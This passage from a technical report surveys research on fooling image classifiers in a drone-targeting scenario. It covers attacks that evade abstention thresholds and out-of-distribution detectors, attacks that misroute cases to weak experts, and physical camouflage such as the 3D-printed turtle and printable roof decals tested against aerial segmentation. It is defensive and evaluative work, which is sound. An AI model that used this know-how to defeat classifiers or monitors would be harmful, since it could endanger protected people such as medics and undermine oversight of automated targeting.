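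Developers can also train a network to reject altered images. They may add a class for such images, so that a classifier for ten kinds of object has eleven outputs, or train the network to make low-confidence predictions on them, so that an ordinary confidence threshold rejects them. Either way, the protection depends on how closely the altered images used in training resemble the attacker's.

### Detectors that failed

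In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods from seven recent papers for detecting altered pictures. They simulated three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that a detector existed. The second knew how its designers had trained it but had no access to it, so they trained a substitute and attacked that. The third knew everything about the detector.

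Six of the ten methods were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even against attackers who did not know about them. Against attackers with full knowledge, five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

Tests of the method with an extra class for altered pictures show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. On handwritten digits, the method caught 98.5% of altered pictures when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-output network directly, they succeeded every time, and the changes they needed were only about 10% larger on average. On small colour photographs, for which its inventors had made no claims, the method did poorly even against the unaware attacker. It had to flag 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of altered ones, which would mean 400 needless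 reviews a day on a road with 1,000 ordinary vans a day.

Tests of an abstaining classifier need an attacker who knows the abstention rule. Suppose a drone's classifier abstains whenever its top probability is below 0.9. An attacker who doesn't know this alters a picture of an ambulance until the label changes to "military", and stops when the probability of that label is 0.6. The classifier abstains, and the testers count this as a success for the defence. An attacker who knew the threshold would continue until the probability reached 0.95, and the classifier would not abstain.

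An army should assume that its enemy knows the rule, since the enemy may capture a drone or train a similar classifier, and pictures that fool one network often fool another. Even when the attacker knows the rule, a poorly designed attack can give false reassurance. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to combine fooling the classifier with evading the detector often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

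Five years later, Tramèr found the same problem in the audit described earlier, in which 12 of 14 published detectors implied implausibly robust classifiers. The results for one detector implied a classifier that was right on 75% of small colour photographs after changes of a certain size, when the best classifier then known was right on 30%. Another detector was tested with changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another. Tramèr's main explanation is that most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

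More recent designers have trained their systems against attackers who know the rule. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its labels. During training, an attack program looks for altered pictures that make the classifier assign a chosen wrong label and also mislead the verifier. The verifier then learns to recover the right label. In use, the system abstains if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. The designers set a separate threshold for each label so that the system abstains on about 5% of ordinary pictures.

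The researchers attacked this system and four simpler ones with attacks tailored to each. On small colour photographs, a plain threshold on the top probability let through 99.4% of the pictures that had fooled the classifier. It did worse than chance at telling altered pictures from ordinary ones, because the altered picture had the higher confidence in about 97% of random pairs. The verifier let through 57%. When they trained it without the tailored attacks, it let through nearly everything.

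This protection did not carry over to every kind of change. The attacks used in training limited how much any one pixel could change. When the limit was instead on the overall size of the change, 96% of the altered photographs got past the verifier. On another set of photographs, only 38% did. Training against an informed attacker helps, but an army can't count on the enemy using the kind of change it trained against.

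### Accuracy and abstention in the 2026 benchmark

Researchers usually judge adversarial training by how many labels a classifier still gets right after an attack. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) asked whether methods that improve this number also produce classifiers that abstain when they should.

The researchers compared six existing methods with one of their own, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of colour pictures, 32 pixels wide, with 10 and 100 kinds of object. They trained a large network (WideResNet-34-10) and a smaller one (PreActResNet-18) with each method. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same four ways of varying the training pictures and the same three random starting points for every method.

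The tests covered ordinary pictures, pictures with 15 kinds of damage such as blur, and pictures under attack. The main attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack programs, which could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Sournac and colleagues also used PGD, which alters a picture in many small steps, and repeated some tests with a limit on the overall size of the change.

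Their main measure, AUGRC, is the average generalised risk as coverage goes from zero to 100%, so lower is better. Generalised risk is the number of wrong labels as a share of all objects, including abstentions. In the first section's example, 16 wrong labels among 800 gave a selective risk of 2%. Adding the 200 abstentions makes the generalised risk 16/1,000, or 1.6%.

Wrong labels and a poor ranking of cases by confidence both raise AUGRC. Suppose a classifier would get 55% of pictures right if it had to label them all, and its confidence scores rank every correct label above every wrong one. It makes no errors until coverage passes 55%, and its generalised risk then rises steadily to 45% at full coverage. Its AUGRC is 0.45 × 0.45 / 2, or about 10%, which is the lowest possible at that accuracy.

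The table shows results for the large network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, trained with the most basic data augmentation. The third column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Training method | Labels right | Correct label ranked higher | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 51.6% | 97.5% | 12.3% |
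| AT-AWP | 53.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 93.0% | 12.8% |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 93.9% | 11.3% |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 93.2% | 11.3% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 93.2% | 14.0% |
| EV-AT (the new method) | 55.4% | 97.0% | 10.7% |

Four of the five other existing methods got more labels right than plain adversarial training, but all five ranked their errors worse. For TRADES, the worse ranking outweighed the gain in accuracy. The same was true of IKL-AT when Sournac and colleagues averaged the results for ordinary and attacked pictures over all four kinds of variation. IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training (69.9% compared with 68.1%), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.0% compared with 7.9%). A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose IKL-AT, even for a system that would abstain.

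In one set of tests under AutoAttack, Sournac and colleagues calculated what share of pictures a classifier could label while keeping its risk at 5%. Three of the strongest existing methods could label between 18% and 26%. An army that insisted on that level of risk would have to review the remaining 74% to 82% of the attacked pictures.

AutoAttack may also make the ranking look better than it would against a real attacker. On average, IKL-AT labeled more pictures correctly under PGD with 100 steps than under AutoAttack. Yet in one set of tests its AUGRC was worse under PGD (14.1%) than under AutoAttack (12.1%). This is probably because AutoAttack normally returns the original picture if it can't change the label, so correct labels keep their high confidence, while PGD always returns an altered picture. Both attacks aim to change the label, and an attacker who also targeted the abstention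 threshold could probably do more damage.

### Evidential adversarial training

The new method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. For example, it might give a van 22 units of evidence for "protected" and 1 for "military". Adding 1 to each gives counts of 23 and 2, and dividing by their total of 25 gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. With no evidence, the counts are 1 and 1, and both probabilities are 0.5. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the probabilities are and becomes narrower as the total count grows. The system abstains when the probabilities are too evenly spread, as measured by their entropy.

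For each training picture, the method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original picture and record the counts.
2. Search for a small change to the picture that moves the logarithms of the counts as far as possible.
3. Calculate a loss for the original picture, which is low if the right class has most of the total count and the wrong classes have little evidence.
4. Add a penalty for how far the counts moved in step 2, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

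The penalty discourages changes to both the label and the confidence. Suppose it prevented any small alteration from multiplying or dividing a count by more than 4.5. In the worst case, the van's counts would go from 23 and 2 to about 5.1 and 9, and the probability of "military" would be 0.64. The label would be wrong, but a system with a threshold of 0.9 would abstain. In practice, the training makes large changes to the counts less likely but doesn't guarantee a limit.

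Averaged over ordinary and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and all four kinds of variation, the large network trained with EV-AT got 71.8% of labels right and had an AUGRC of 6.5%, compared with 70.3% and 7.7% for TRADES-AWP, the best existing method. EV-AT also took about a third less time to train. With a limit on the overall size of the change, EV-AT's AUGRC was 2.5% and IKL-AT's was 3.6%.

In the table, EV-AT ranks its errors about as well as plain adversarial training, so it seems to outperform that method because it gets more labels right. IKL-AT gets slightly more labels right than EV-AT, so EV-AT's advantage over IKL-AT seems to come from ranking its errors better.

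Sournac and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the penalty in step 4, the network got fewer than 1% of labels right under attack. When the penalty used the counts instead of their logarithms, average AUGRC worsened from 6.7% to 10.3%. The special attack in step 2 mattered much less. Replacing it with one that only tried to change the label gave a slightly better AUGRC of 6.4%.

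EV-AT did worse than IKL-AT on CIFAR-100 with basic variation, getting 27.8% of labels right under attack compared with 30.8%, and its AUGRC was also worse. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, EV-AT had a better AUGRC than IKL-AT in both comparisons, but even EV-AT got only about 19% of labels right under attack. Because it mislabels about four in five attacked pictures when it has to choose, it would need to abstain on most of them, however well it ranked them.

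### Returning a set of labels

A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by returning more than one label. In conformal prediction, the designer picks a target rate, such as 90%, and the system returns sets of labels that should contain the true label at that rate. For the drone, a set containing both "protected" and "military" amounts to an abstention.

To build these sets, the designer takes calibration pictures with known labels and scores how badly the true label fits each one. The designer then sets a cut-off so that 90% of these pictures score at or below it. For a new picture, the set includes every label that scores at or below the cut-off. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the true label "coverage", which differs from the share of inputs that a selective classifier labels.

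The 90% guarantee holds only if new pictures resemble the calibration pictures, and an attack breaks that assumption. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) calibrated ordinary prediction sets on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and found that they contained the true label less often under attack. Sets designed to allow for changes up to a chosen size still met the guarantee.

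A guarantee that holds under attack may still be of little use if the prediction sets are large. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared six training methods on CIFAR-100 under attack. With every method, the sets contained the true label about 90% of the time, but the average set contained 58 of the 100 classes with one method and 17 with the best. If the drone's sets were as uninformative, most would probably contain both labels, and it would abstain on most inputs.

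The designer also has to guess how strong the enemy's attack will be. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which a system calibrated against an attack of one strength stays close to its target under an attack of a different strength. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) offers a way to keep the sets small, using networks whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. It also calculates how far the 90% guarantee could fall for any size of change to the input, so a commander could decide whether the remaining guarantee was good enough.

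The target is also an average over all pictures. If 950 of 1,000 vehicles are military and 50 are ambulances, the sets could leave out the true label for every ambulance and still be right 95% of the time. Calibrating each class separately would fix this for ordinary pictures, but not for attacked ones.

### Passing cases to the wrong expert

If a system can send cases to several experts, an attacker can target the rule that chooses between them. Montreuil and colleagues, who developed the SARD training method, measured the damage from such attacks on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts. One expert was competent on only a few classes, and the attacker knew which expert that was.

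An ordinary two-stage system got 72.8% of unaltered pictures right. This fell to 17.2% when small changes to the pictures sent cases to the wrong place, and to 13.4% when the changes steered them to the weak expert. With SARD, the system got 67.0% right on unaltered pictures, about six percentage points fewer, but 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% under the second. In a test on finding objects in photographs, with one expert trained on animals and another on vehicles, SARD lowered the score on unaltered photographs only from 44.4 to 43.9. Under attack, the system scored 39.0 with SARD and 9.7 without it.

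The attack in these experiments changed where a case was sent but not the experts' answers. This is a reasonable model of a subtle pattern that a human reviewer wouldn't notice, but not of convincing medical markings.

*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to systems that learn to label and to defer at the same time. An altered picture can make such a system assign the wrong label and also fail to send the picture to the expert who would have corrected it.

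### Scoring the two errors separately

These image tests make small changes to everyday pictures. CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks but none for ambulances, and the tests treat mistaking a truck for a frog as no worse than mistaking it for a car. The results are most relevant to an enemy who adds a subtle pattern to a vehicle that people can still recognise. They are much less relevant to a red cross on a roof, which changes many pixels by far more than 8 brightness levels.

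AUGRC also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a tester attacks two systems with 1,000 pictures of protected objects and 1,000 of military ones, and gets these invented results:

| Result | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected object labelled "military" | 10 | 190 |
| Military object labelled "protected" | 190 | 10 |
| Abstained on protected object | 200 | 200 |
| Abstained on military object | 200 | 200 |

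Both systems have 80% coverage and 12.5% selective risk. With the penalties from the first section, 20 for attacking a protected object and 1 for sparing a military one, system A's errors total 390 and system B's total 3,810.

A better test would report each row as a share of all attacked objects of that kind. Users could then work out results for any disguise rate. If 30% of 1,000 vehicles were military, system A would label about 7 protected vehicles "military" and 57 military vehicles "protected". The tester should also vary the threshold for each label separately, since an army might demand much more confidence before accepting "military" than before accepting "protected".

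The simulated attackers would need to know these thresholds and try to cause each kind of error. They should also try to force abstentions, since an enemy can gain from those too. The pictures should include real medical vehicles, disguised trucks and civilians whom an enemy has made to look armed. Someone would have to establish the true status of each from records or an inspection, because the picture alone may not show it.

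Such a test would also need many separate cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of attacked ambulances are labeled "military", a tester would need to test about 600 of them with no failures. Ten pictures of the same ambulance would not count as ten cases, since a weakness that affects one picture probably affects the others.

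## Laboratory tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs under attack

The attacks in the previous section altered pictures of objects that the classifier had learned to recognise. A drone will also film things that the classifier's training data did not include, such as a new model of truck or a farm trailer with a red cross on a bedsheet. A softmax classifier still divides all its confidence between "military" and "protected" when it sees them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection therefore adds a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, so that the system can abstain on them.

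A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one. An ambulance half hidden by trees may get a probability near 0.5 even if such sights are common in the training data, while a combine harvester may get 0.99 for "military" even if it is entirely new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looked at photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Classifiers were unsure about these photographs even though they came from the same source as the training data. Scores based on uncertainty were only slightly better than chance at telling them from pictures of unknown objects.

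### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the top probability, which selective classifiers also use. The energy score instead uses the raw scores that go into softmax. It raises e to the power of each one, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the total. (Strictly, the energy is minus this number.)

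The van from the first section had raw scores of 3 and 0.5. Suppose a photograph of a cow gets 0.5 and −2.

| Picture | Top probability | Logarithm of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Van | 0.92 | 3.08 |
| Cow | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The top probabilities are equal because softmax depends only on the difference between the raw scores, which is 2.5 in both cases. The energy score also depends on how large the raw scores are, so a threshold of 2 would flag the cow and accept the van. But a real network might not give a cow low raw scores.

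A third kind of score uses features, the numbers that a network computes just before its raw scores. The detector finds the average features of each class in the training data and measures how far a new picture is from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, accounts for how much the training pictures vary. If ambulances average 10 on some feature with a standard deviation of 2, a van at 16 is three standard deviations away, but it would be only one away if the standard deviation were 6.

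Researchers usually judge detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar picture gets a more familiar score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a result near 0% means the detector almost always scores the unfamiliar picture as more familiar. Another measure is the share of unfamiliar pictures the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found that, without an attacker, this share averaged more than 60% for scores based on the network's output.

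### Training on sample outliers

Developers can also use outlier exposure, which trains the network on added pictures that belong to none of its classes and penalises it for any prediction on them that is not spread evenly across the labels. The drone's classifier, for example, would be trained to give each label 0.5 when shown a cow. An ambiguous ambulance could get the same output, so a reviewer would not know whether the classifier had abstained because the object was unfamiliar or because it was ambiguous.

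Li, Lu and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the sample outliers. Outlier exposure also made the classifier worse at recognising familiar objects in noisy or otherwise altered pictures, lowering accuracy by more than 10% across the collections they tested. That would be a serious drawback for a drone that has to work in smoke and dust.

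Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in that class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Likewise, if an army used cows and boats as its examples, the extra class might be little help with an odd-looking truck.

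### Two attacks on a detector

An enemy can alter an unfamiliar object so that it looks familiar. A new kind of missile carrier might then pass the check for unfamiliar inputs and get the label "protected". The enemy can also make a familiar object look unfamiliar, so that the system abstains. Like other forced abstentions, this could let a military truck escape or overload the reviewers.

In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) tested both attacks on several detectors, including their own. The familiar pictures came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from six other collections. The attacker knew the detector and could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives AUROC when the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects.

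| Training method | No attack | Familiar pictures altered | Unfamiliar pictures altered | Both altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure | 90.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 91.4% | 3.3% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| TRADES | 71.7% | 57.3% | 58.6% | 44.5% |
| ATD | 80.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 35.0% |
| HALO | 83.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 48.9% |

Ordinary outlier exposure did well without an attack, but under attack it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. ATOM trains on altered outliers but not on altered familiar pictures, and gained some protection against only one of the two attacks. TRADES does the reverse and resisted both attacks to some extent, but it was a weak detector even without an attack.

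It is debatable whether a detector should accept a picture of a familiar object that an attacker has altered. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that it should, because treating every altered picture as unfamiliar causes needless alarms. Their training method raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about 7 percentage points over ATD, averaged across five attacks and one test without an attack. Under Tramèr's definition of a robust detector, by contrast, abstaining on an altered ambulance counts as a success. It probably is one for an army with good reviewers and time to spare, but each such abstention would help an enemy trying to exhaust the reviewers.

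### Training against both attacks

HALO trains a network on familiar pictures and sample outliers at once. The loss is low when the network labels familiar pictures correctly, spreads its predictions evenly for outliers, and barely changes its predictions when either kind of picture is slightly altered. A further term uses more strongly altered familiar pictures, with labels from an ordinary network, to limit the reduction in ordinary accuracy.

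Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a small network that sorted points on a plane to show why both sets matter. Training it only against attacks on familiar points left it open to attacks on outliers, and vice versa. Training against both gave perfect results on that simple task. On photographs, however, HALO's AUROC was about seven percentage points lower than that of outlier exposure when there was no attack, and slightly worse than guessing when the attacker altered both kinds of picture. When CIFAR-100 supplied the familiar pictures, no method in the study exceeded 50% AUROC under the double attack.

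AROS, the method in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024), has much better results. It trains a classifier against attacks, then creates artificial outliers from unlikely combinations of the classifier's features. An added layer moves each set of features step by step towards a resting point, with separate resting points for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If an attacker shifts the features slightly, they should still end up near the same resting point.

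With CIFAR-10 images as the familiar inputs and CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar ones, AROS had an AUROC of 88.2% without an attack and 80.1% after a 1,000-step attack on both. The strongest attack in the study reduced the AUROC to 76.4%. AROS's lead over HALO probably isn't due to an easier test, since ATD scored about the same in both studies (35.0% and 37.1%). On ImageNet, where the attacker could change each pixel by only 4 levels, AROS averaged about 80% before the attack and 71% after it.

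Almost all of this protection depends on the resting points. When Mirzaei and Mathis trained the added layer with an ordinary loss, AUROC under attack fell from 80.1% to 17.6%. An attacker would therefore target that layer. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) studied a different defence and found that an attack tailored to it typically lowered detection scores by 5 to 10 percentage points more than a standard attack did.

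*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, which is designed for existing networks, so an army that can't retrain its classifier could use it. ROSS makes 25 copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and calculates an ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) score for every copy, with higher scores for more familiar pictures. It takes the median and raises it if the scores agree closely, because unfamiliar pictures tend to have less stable scores. It does this only for pictures that already look fairly familiar, since some very strange pictures have stable but low scores.

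When an attacker altered unfamiliar pictures by up to 8 levels, the top probability had an average AUROC of 3.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.8% for the best version of ROSS. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, ROSS still accepted about 82% of the altered unfamiliar ones.

Choosing the amount of noise also involves a compromise. In one version of ROSS, very light noise gave an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% with one. Heavy noise gave 58.8% and 50.5%, which narrowed the gap but left both figures close to the 50% expected from guessing.

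### Certified detectors

Every result so far depends on the attacks that the researchers tried. A certified detector instead comes with a proof that no change up to a given size can push its score past a given limit. One technique, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values that each pixel could take after an attack and calculates the range of possible outputs at each layer. If these ranges show that the top probability for an altered image of a cow can't exceed 0.7, a system that abstains below 0.9 will always abstain on that image.

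This need not make the classifier much less accurate. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reported almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. A later method, in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), aimed for no loss. It protects only against attacks that make unfamiliar pictures look familiar, because protecting familiar pictures usually reduces accuracy. An attacker could still make real ambulances look unfamiliar.

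The guarantees also tend to be weak at the usual attack strength. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that certified detectors could not compete with adversarially trained ones when the attacker could change each pixel by 8 levels.

Randomised smoothing offers another kind of certificate, based on a network's outputs for many noisy copies of a picture. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds a second network that removes the noise, so that standard OOD detectors can have certificates too. These certificates are only probably correct. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and notes that each picture needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs through the network. A drone might not have time for that many runs. Neither kind of certificate covers a change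 as large as a newly painted red cross.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A commander cares more about whether a van's label is wrong than about whether the van is unfamiliar. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vans are unfamiliar, and a perfect OOD detector flags exactly those. The classifier would have labelled 40 of them correctly and 10 incorrectly, and it also mislabels 30 familiar vans. The detector has an AUROC of 100%, yet it causes 40 needless abstentions and misses 30 of the classifier's 40 errors.

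For this reason, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they discard (*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, 2022). Their experiments showed that very good scores on out-of-distribution detection can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores doesn't identify the one that best catches errors.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual scores are unsuited to finding unfamiliar inputs because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Using a distance score to separate dogs from familiar pictures gave an AUROC of 53.7%.

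Larger networks learn more features, but this reduces the problem only slowly. The researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures to find the best result any method could get from a network's features. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect in a difficult test.

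Some poor results in this field have simpler causes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced a failure on one benchmark to a class that appeared in both the training data and the supposedly unfamiliar test set. Fixing the mistake raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this finding as a complement to the argument of Li, Lu and colleagues. The finding doesn't refute that argument, but it suggests caution about blaming every bad score on the method.

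The choice of score matters too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 differently trained versions of the same network. The top probability separated correct labels from wrong ones well, which is what Guérin and colleagues want a monitor to do. Average OOD detection improved and then declined as the classifiers became more accurate, so the most accurate classifier may not be the best at detecting unfamiliar vehicles.

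A more practical reply is that OOD detection doesn't have to catch every error by itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes it as one part of a monitor that also checks the sensors, the context and the model's outputs. This seems right for the drone, which could have one threshold for doubt between labels and another for unfamiliarity. The reviewer still couldn't tell from an OOD flag what was wrong. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar picture overlapped heavily, and pictures that an attacker had altered were scored as more familiar than photographs of butterflies.

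### What familiar examples can't teach

There are also mathematical limits on learning from familiar inputs to detect unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that this is impossible in some settings and give conditions under which it is possible in others. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the impossibility results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. Roughly, the weaker standard allows the amount of data needed to depend on the particular problem, while the stricter one requires a single amount that is enough for every problem. An army might not know in advance how much data its problem required.

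An example from Li, Lu and colleagues, adapted here to vans, shows one source of the difficulty. Suppose genuine ambulances average 0 on some measurement and disguised trucks average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector trained only on ambulances flags the vans furthest from 0, so it scores a van at −3 as more suspicious than one at 2. But if ambulances and trucks are equally common, the van at −3 is about 3,000 times as likely to be an ambulance as a truck, while the van at 2 is about seven times as likely to be a truck as an ambulance.

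Even a perfect description of ambulances can't correct this ranking, because it contains no information about trucks. Rejectron, the batch method from the section on proofs, gets some of that information from the unlabelled test inputs.

### New vehicles and radar images

Most of these tests use image collections that look very different from each other, such as photographs and handwritten digits. A military classifier, however, might train only on drone footage of vehicles, and an unknown vehicle would appear in the same kind of footage. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied networks trained on a single kind of image. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, a detector built on a separate "teacher" network also accepted 1.1% of pictures from other domains and 81.2% of pictures showing new classes from the same domain. The paper calls detecting new classes within the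 same domain "largely unsolved".

Radar researchers have tested a similar task on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of vehicles. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes it as a key benchmark for the past three decades. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists the ten types of vehicle in the public version, which include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, but no ambulance.

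In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), a classifier learned seven of the ten types, and the other three served as unfamiliar inputs. Detection of these three improved significantly when the classifier had more examples of each known type. The experiment did not include an attacker.

A classifier can be worse at recognising a known type of vehicle when the individual vehicle was not in its training data. In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017), the best network recognised 96.2% of radar images of vehicles whose serial numbers were in the training data, and 89.8% of images of vehicles with new serial numbers. Damage, cargo or repairs could plausibly make the difference larger in war.

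Another gap in tests on moving cameras is that very few OOD detectors work on systems that have to find objects as well as label them, as a drone's system does. Most work on classifiers that label whole images, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that land using a camera.

### Crude disguises, good copies and improvised ambulances

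OOD detection should be most useful against crude disguises. A tank with a red cross on its turret is unlike any ambulance in the training data, and a feature-based score might well flag it. An ammunition truck made to look like a standard ambulance closely resembles the training data, and a perfect copy gets the same score as a real ambulance.

A real ambulance can also look strange, because medics who have lost their vehicles may use a delivery van, a pickup or a bus. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 vehicles with red crosses pass a drone whose detector accepts 95% of standard ambulances and flags 80% of improvised ambulances and 80% of crude disguises.

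| Vehicle | Number | Flagged as unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ambulance | 900 | 45 |
| Improvised ambulance | 40 | 32 |
| Crudely disguised truck | 20 | 16 |
| Truck that perfectly copies a standard ambulance | 40 | 2 |

The detector catches most of the crude disguises, but it misses 38 of the 40 perfect copies, and 77 of the 95 vehicles it flags are real ambulances. An operator who took a flag as a sign of deception would be wrong about four times in five. The medics with the fewest resources would bear most of the risk, since the detector flags 80% of improvised ambulances and only 5% of standard ones.

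Designers could add improvised ambulances to the training data so that the detector accepts more of them. But if the detector learns to accept a pickup with a red cross on a bedsheet as familiar, the enemy can pass the check by marking a pickup the same way.

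## Physical trials of camouflage against image classifiers

Most of the attacks in the last two sections altered image files. An enemy usually can't reach a drone's files, so it has to alter the vehicle itself with paint, printed sheets or some other covering. It also doesn't choose the height and angle from which the drone films the vehicle. Researchers have tested physical alterations on 3D prints, model cars and a few real cars. They have mostly measured whether software fails to find the object, rather than whether it labels a military truck "protected".

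### The turtle and the baseball

By 2017, researchers knew that an altered image often stopped fooling a classifier when the camera angle or lighting changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) tested whether a solid object could keep fooling a classifier despite such changes. They made the plastic turtle described in the first section and a baseball, and randomly chose "rifle" as the turtle's false label and "espresso" as the baseball's. They photographed each object 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints and ran the photographs through a standard classifier.

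| Object | Chosen false label | Some other wrong label | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In simulated photographs of 200 other altered objects, it gave the chosen label 83% of the time on average. The altered turtle print produced its chosen label about as often as the simulated objects did, and the altered baseball print did so less often.

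This trial is unusual because the attackers picked the false label in advance. An enemy who wants a truck to pass as an ambulance needs the same kind of control. But the percentages are based on the top label at any confidence, so they don't show how many of the 82 "rifle" photographs a system with a threshold of 0.9 would have abstained on. Each photograph also showed a single object close up, and the classifier didn't have to find it first.

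### Why a pattern can fail on a real object

A pattern added to an image file has to work in only that image, but one painted on a vehicle has to work in every picture of it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested this on simulated aerial images with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle. When they fitted a separate roof decal to each of 24 images, the model missed the vehicle in all 24. When they used the same printable decal for every vehicle and view, it missed the vehicle in 10.

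Printing changes the colours too. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the results were about 46% less vivid than the colours they had requested. In simulation, decals limited to printable colours worked better than unrestricted ones against three of six segmentation models and worse against two of four detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. A defender therefore can't rely on printing to weaken a decal.

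A camera captures less fine detail from farther away. At the resolution Shrestha and colleagues used to design the decals, a decal two metres wide covers about 36 pixels, and each pixel blends roughly seven cells of the pattern in each direction. Against one segmentation model, with the camera almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded in 69% of views from 19 to 30 metres up and in 4% from 50 to 63 metres.

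A slanted view shrinks a flat decal and brings the sides of the vehicle into the picture. Against the same model, the success rate was 29% when the camera pointed within 10 degrees of vertical and zero in the 80 views beyond 60 degrees. Light made less difference: the rate was 17% in the morning, 12% at midday and 11% in the evening. The simulated camera didn't move, so these results don't account for motion blur.

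### Simulated cars

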